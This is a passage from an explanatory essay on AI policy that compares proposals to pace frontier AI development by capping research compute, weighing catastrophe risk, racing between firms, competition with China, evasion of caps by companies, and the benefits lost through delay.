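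The resulting delay is shorter than this suggests because total compute keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, and compute doubles every six months. Halving the share of compute used for research extends that period by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if compute were not growing.

The same equations give a rough check on the AI Futures Project's estimate. Cutting the research share from 66% to 15% reduces speed to about 48% and delays the end of the period by a little over nine months, close to the project's figure of a year. Gan took the 18 months from the project, so the two estimates are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker support.

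In the model, danger comes partly from having a capable AI in use at all, so it builds up month by month, and partly from each step to a stronger AI. Slowing down lengthens the first kind of exposure without shortening the steps. It helps because safety research has more time to produce knowledge that reduces both. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

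At full speed, half the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and P is 75%. Gan then moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, until customers have lost about two months' worth of the services they would have received during the period. P falls to 51%. If P starts at 25% instead, it falls to 14%. In both cases H drops by roughly half.

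These percentages describe an assumed scenario, not a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also followed that example in setting the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. The result that safety compute removes about half the risk therefore partly reflects the assumption that safety research works well.

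The fall to 51% also involves no slowdown, since capability research keeps its full share and every new capability arrives on schedule. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better. If the model is right, a minimum share for safety research might achieve more than one would expect from its supporters' emphasis on pacing. Setting such a minimum is still differential development, because protection arrives sooner relative to the hazard.

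Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends on how useful the company's research chips would be to customers once the period of rapid development ends. If the company could then give customers all of those chips, any delay would deprive them of a lot of service, so they would lose less by giving up some service now. If the chips would be of little use to customers, delay would harm them less, and capability research should give up some compute too.

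In Gan's main scenario, the break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after development ends. The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute. In one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less in either case, which supports proposals to cap that research.

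A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), examines whether a regulator can guarantee limits on both risk and delay. It considers a monthly risk limit close to the AI Futures Project's 1% and a maximum delay of 12 months. Without new safety knowledge, the final model in the paper's scenario would be about 57 times as risky as the limit allows. Even if the company used all its compute for safety research, learning enough to meet the limit would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months it has. The regulator can keep both guarantees only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a law that guaranteed both limits could prove impossible to obey.

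One reply is to adjust the limit as evidence comes in. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who doesn't know what a company has learned about its technology or how far its interests differ from the public's. They prove that the best guaranteed result comes from capping how much the company may scale up in each period and revising the cap as the regulator learns more. This is also the only such rule that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Amodei's waiting period, which an agency could lengthen, somewhat resembles this rule, but the theorem doesn't determine how many days the wait should last.

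### Whether companies would slow down without a law

Companies might slow down without a law if they feared a disaster enough. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. While the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

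The outcome depends on how dangerous it is for the firms to develop AI faster than they can make it safe. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable because each firm has too much to lose, and the firms can keep each other to a safe pace. At intermediate risk, either pattern can persist, so the firms may race only because each expects the other to.

In a simple case, two equal firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both keep to the pace of safety research. If getting ahead of safety research always carries the same risk, racing is worse for both firms once that risk exceeds 10% a year. But a firm that pulls ahead alone gains more than 10 percentage points, so it may still be tempted to race when the risk is above 10%.

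Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits. In their model, a disaster that killed many people but left the companies in business would give them no reason to slow down, so slowing them would require a law. Restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the public.

They also find that restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide new abilities until they release a product, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. AI companies can do this now, and their internal models are far ahead of their public ones. Independent checks on compute could therefore make voluntary restraint more stable even if no cap followed.

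### China and other competitors

The most common objection to slowing frontier AI is that it would hand the lead to China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), from the research group Forethought, replies that the important American advantage is its lead of about nine to one over China in compute, not its models' lead of a few months. With that much compute, American companies could run far more AI workers than China even if their models were equally good. Parrack takes the safety case for slowing down as given and asks only whether the United States could do so without falling behind China.

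Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally good models. The speed advantage is roughly the square root of the compute advantage, as in Gan's model. If both companies start with 66% of their compute on capability research and only the American one obeys the 15% cap, its research compute would fall to about 0.8 times its rival's (3.5 × 15/66). It would then advance about 11% more slowly, not counting the help it gets from better models. A cap of about 19% would give the two companies equal research compute, and a cap of 38% would give the American company twice as much as its rival.

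Moderate pacing thus looks compatible with keeping the American lead, but the AI Futures Project's preferred cap would slowly use it up. The result would be worse if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies stayed separate, or if American export controls on chips failed. Parrack discusses both dangers.

Slower American progress would also slow China to some extent. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have less to copy, since they train on the outputs of American models and could steal the models or the methods behind them. Parrack adds that American companies are not on course to protect their models from a foreign government, and that an American lead is worth little if China can steal the models overnight. A slowdown would give the companies time to improve security, but would help only if they used the time for that.

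Leakage still limits what one country can gain by acting alone. Gan cites AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months and that its closest rival would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Delays of several years would require an agreement with China, which the AI Futures Project wants and Amodei lists as his third step. Such an agreement would be harder to verify than the ozone treaty, because air sampling cannot detect a hidden training run.

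### Hidden compute and misleading labels

Companies could evade a cap by using undeclared chips, renting compute or buying research from others, or labelling capability research as something else. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic accounting would not withstand such evasion, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

If that means six points of a company's total compute, a developer reporting 15% could be using 21%. With Gan's exponent, it would advance about 18% faster than its report implied. That would matter in a close race, but most of the slowdown would remain. A cap can therefore work despite some cheating, but a complete ban on training above a certain size could fail if one secret run produced the forbidden model.

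Restrictions on AI capability research raise the same problem as restrictions on gain-of-function research, where a scientist must decide in advance whether her work is prohibited. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capability research, but suggest that an exact line matters little as long as nobody can use the permitted category for work that greatly improves models. Their broad definition makes evasion harder, but it discourages safety methods that also improve products, which are the methods companies are most likely to adopt.

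False reports need a penalty as well. Dean and Larsen would first put the figures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them as soon as possible to financial statements or another channel with real liability. They expect executives who could be punished for a wrong figure to check it much more carefully.

### Protecting established companies

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A percentage cap tends to preserve the largest companies' lead. If two companies each use 15% of their compute for research, the one with four times the compute still has four times as much for research. Requiring companies to shift chips to customers could also give the largest ones more to sell and help them undercut newcomers.

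SB 27 partly avoids this by exempting developers that spend less than $1 billion a year on frontier research. Smaller companies could then catch up while the largest held back, but this would reduce the delay, and frontier research could also move to exempt companies, so a legislature has to choose between fairness to newcomers and a firm limit on frontier development.

An agency with discretion to block a model or lengthen its waiting period could favour companies that support the government. Amodei therefore wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A fixed cap has the advantage of leaving officials less to decide than a case-by-case judgement of risk would.

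### The benefits people would lose

Amodei, who supports pacing, also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Delay would likewise mean that some people die before a cure arrives, and Gan's measure of lost services barely reflects these deaths.

A cap on capability research would still let people use existing models. In the AI Futures Project's illustration, customers' share of compute more than doubles, so current AI should become cheaper and more widely available, while better AI would arrive later. How much a cap would delay medical cures depends on whether existing models are good enough to find them, with laboratories and clinical trials as the main obstacle, or whether progress requires stronger models.

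About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. Even in the extreme case where advanced AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would be worth it, counting only people alive today, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who accepts even the lower of Gan's two starting risks, 25%, and expects the delay to reduce it substantially would easily choose to wait, but someone who puts the whole risk below 0.75% would not. Studies of compute shares cannot settle that disagreement about the size of the risk.

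### Pacing or a halt

Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

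Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long safety research needs. Amodei expects a year or two to make a large difference. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years, even with AI's help, and that no purely American measure can provide that much time. Nobody has a good measure of progress in safety research, so its record offers little help in deciding between them. If Lifland is right, a 90-day waiting period and a 15% cap are useful mainly for practice and to allow time for diplomacy.

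A pause would not remove the danger from existing AI models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that has overtaken safety research still risks disaster during a pause until safety research catches up. The effect of a pause also depends on how companies use the compute they would otherwise have used for research. If they used it to serve more customers, as in the AI Futures Project's first option, safety researchers would have more time but no more chips.

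The two sides agree on more of the immediate steps than it seems from their language. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, mandatory testing and evaluators inside companies, and would lengthen the waiting period. He objects to Amodei's preference for blocking models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards, because he would rather limit research compute directly. Halting capability research would mean capping its compute at zero, and auditors would still have to check how the chips were being used unless a government switched them off.
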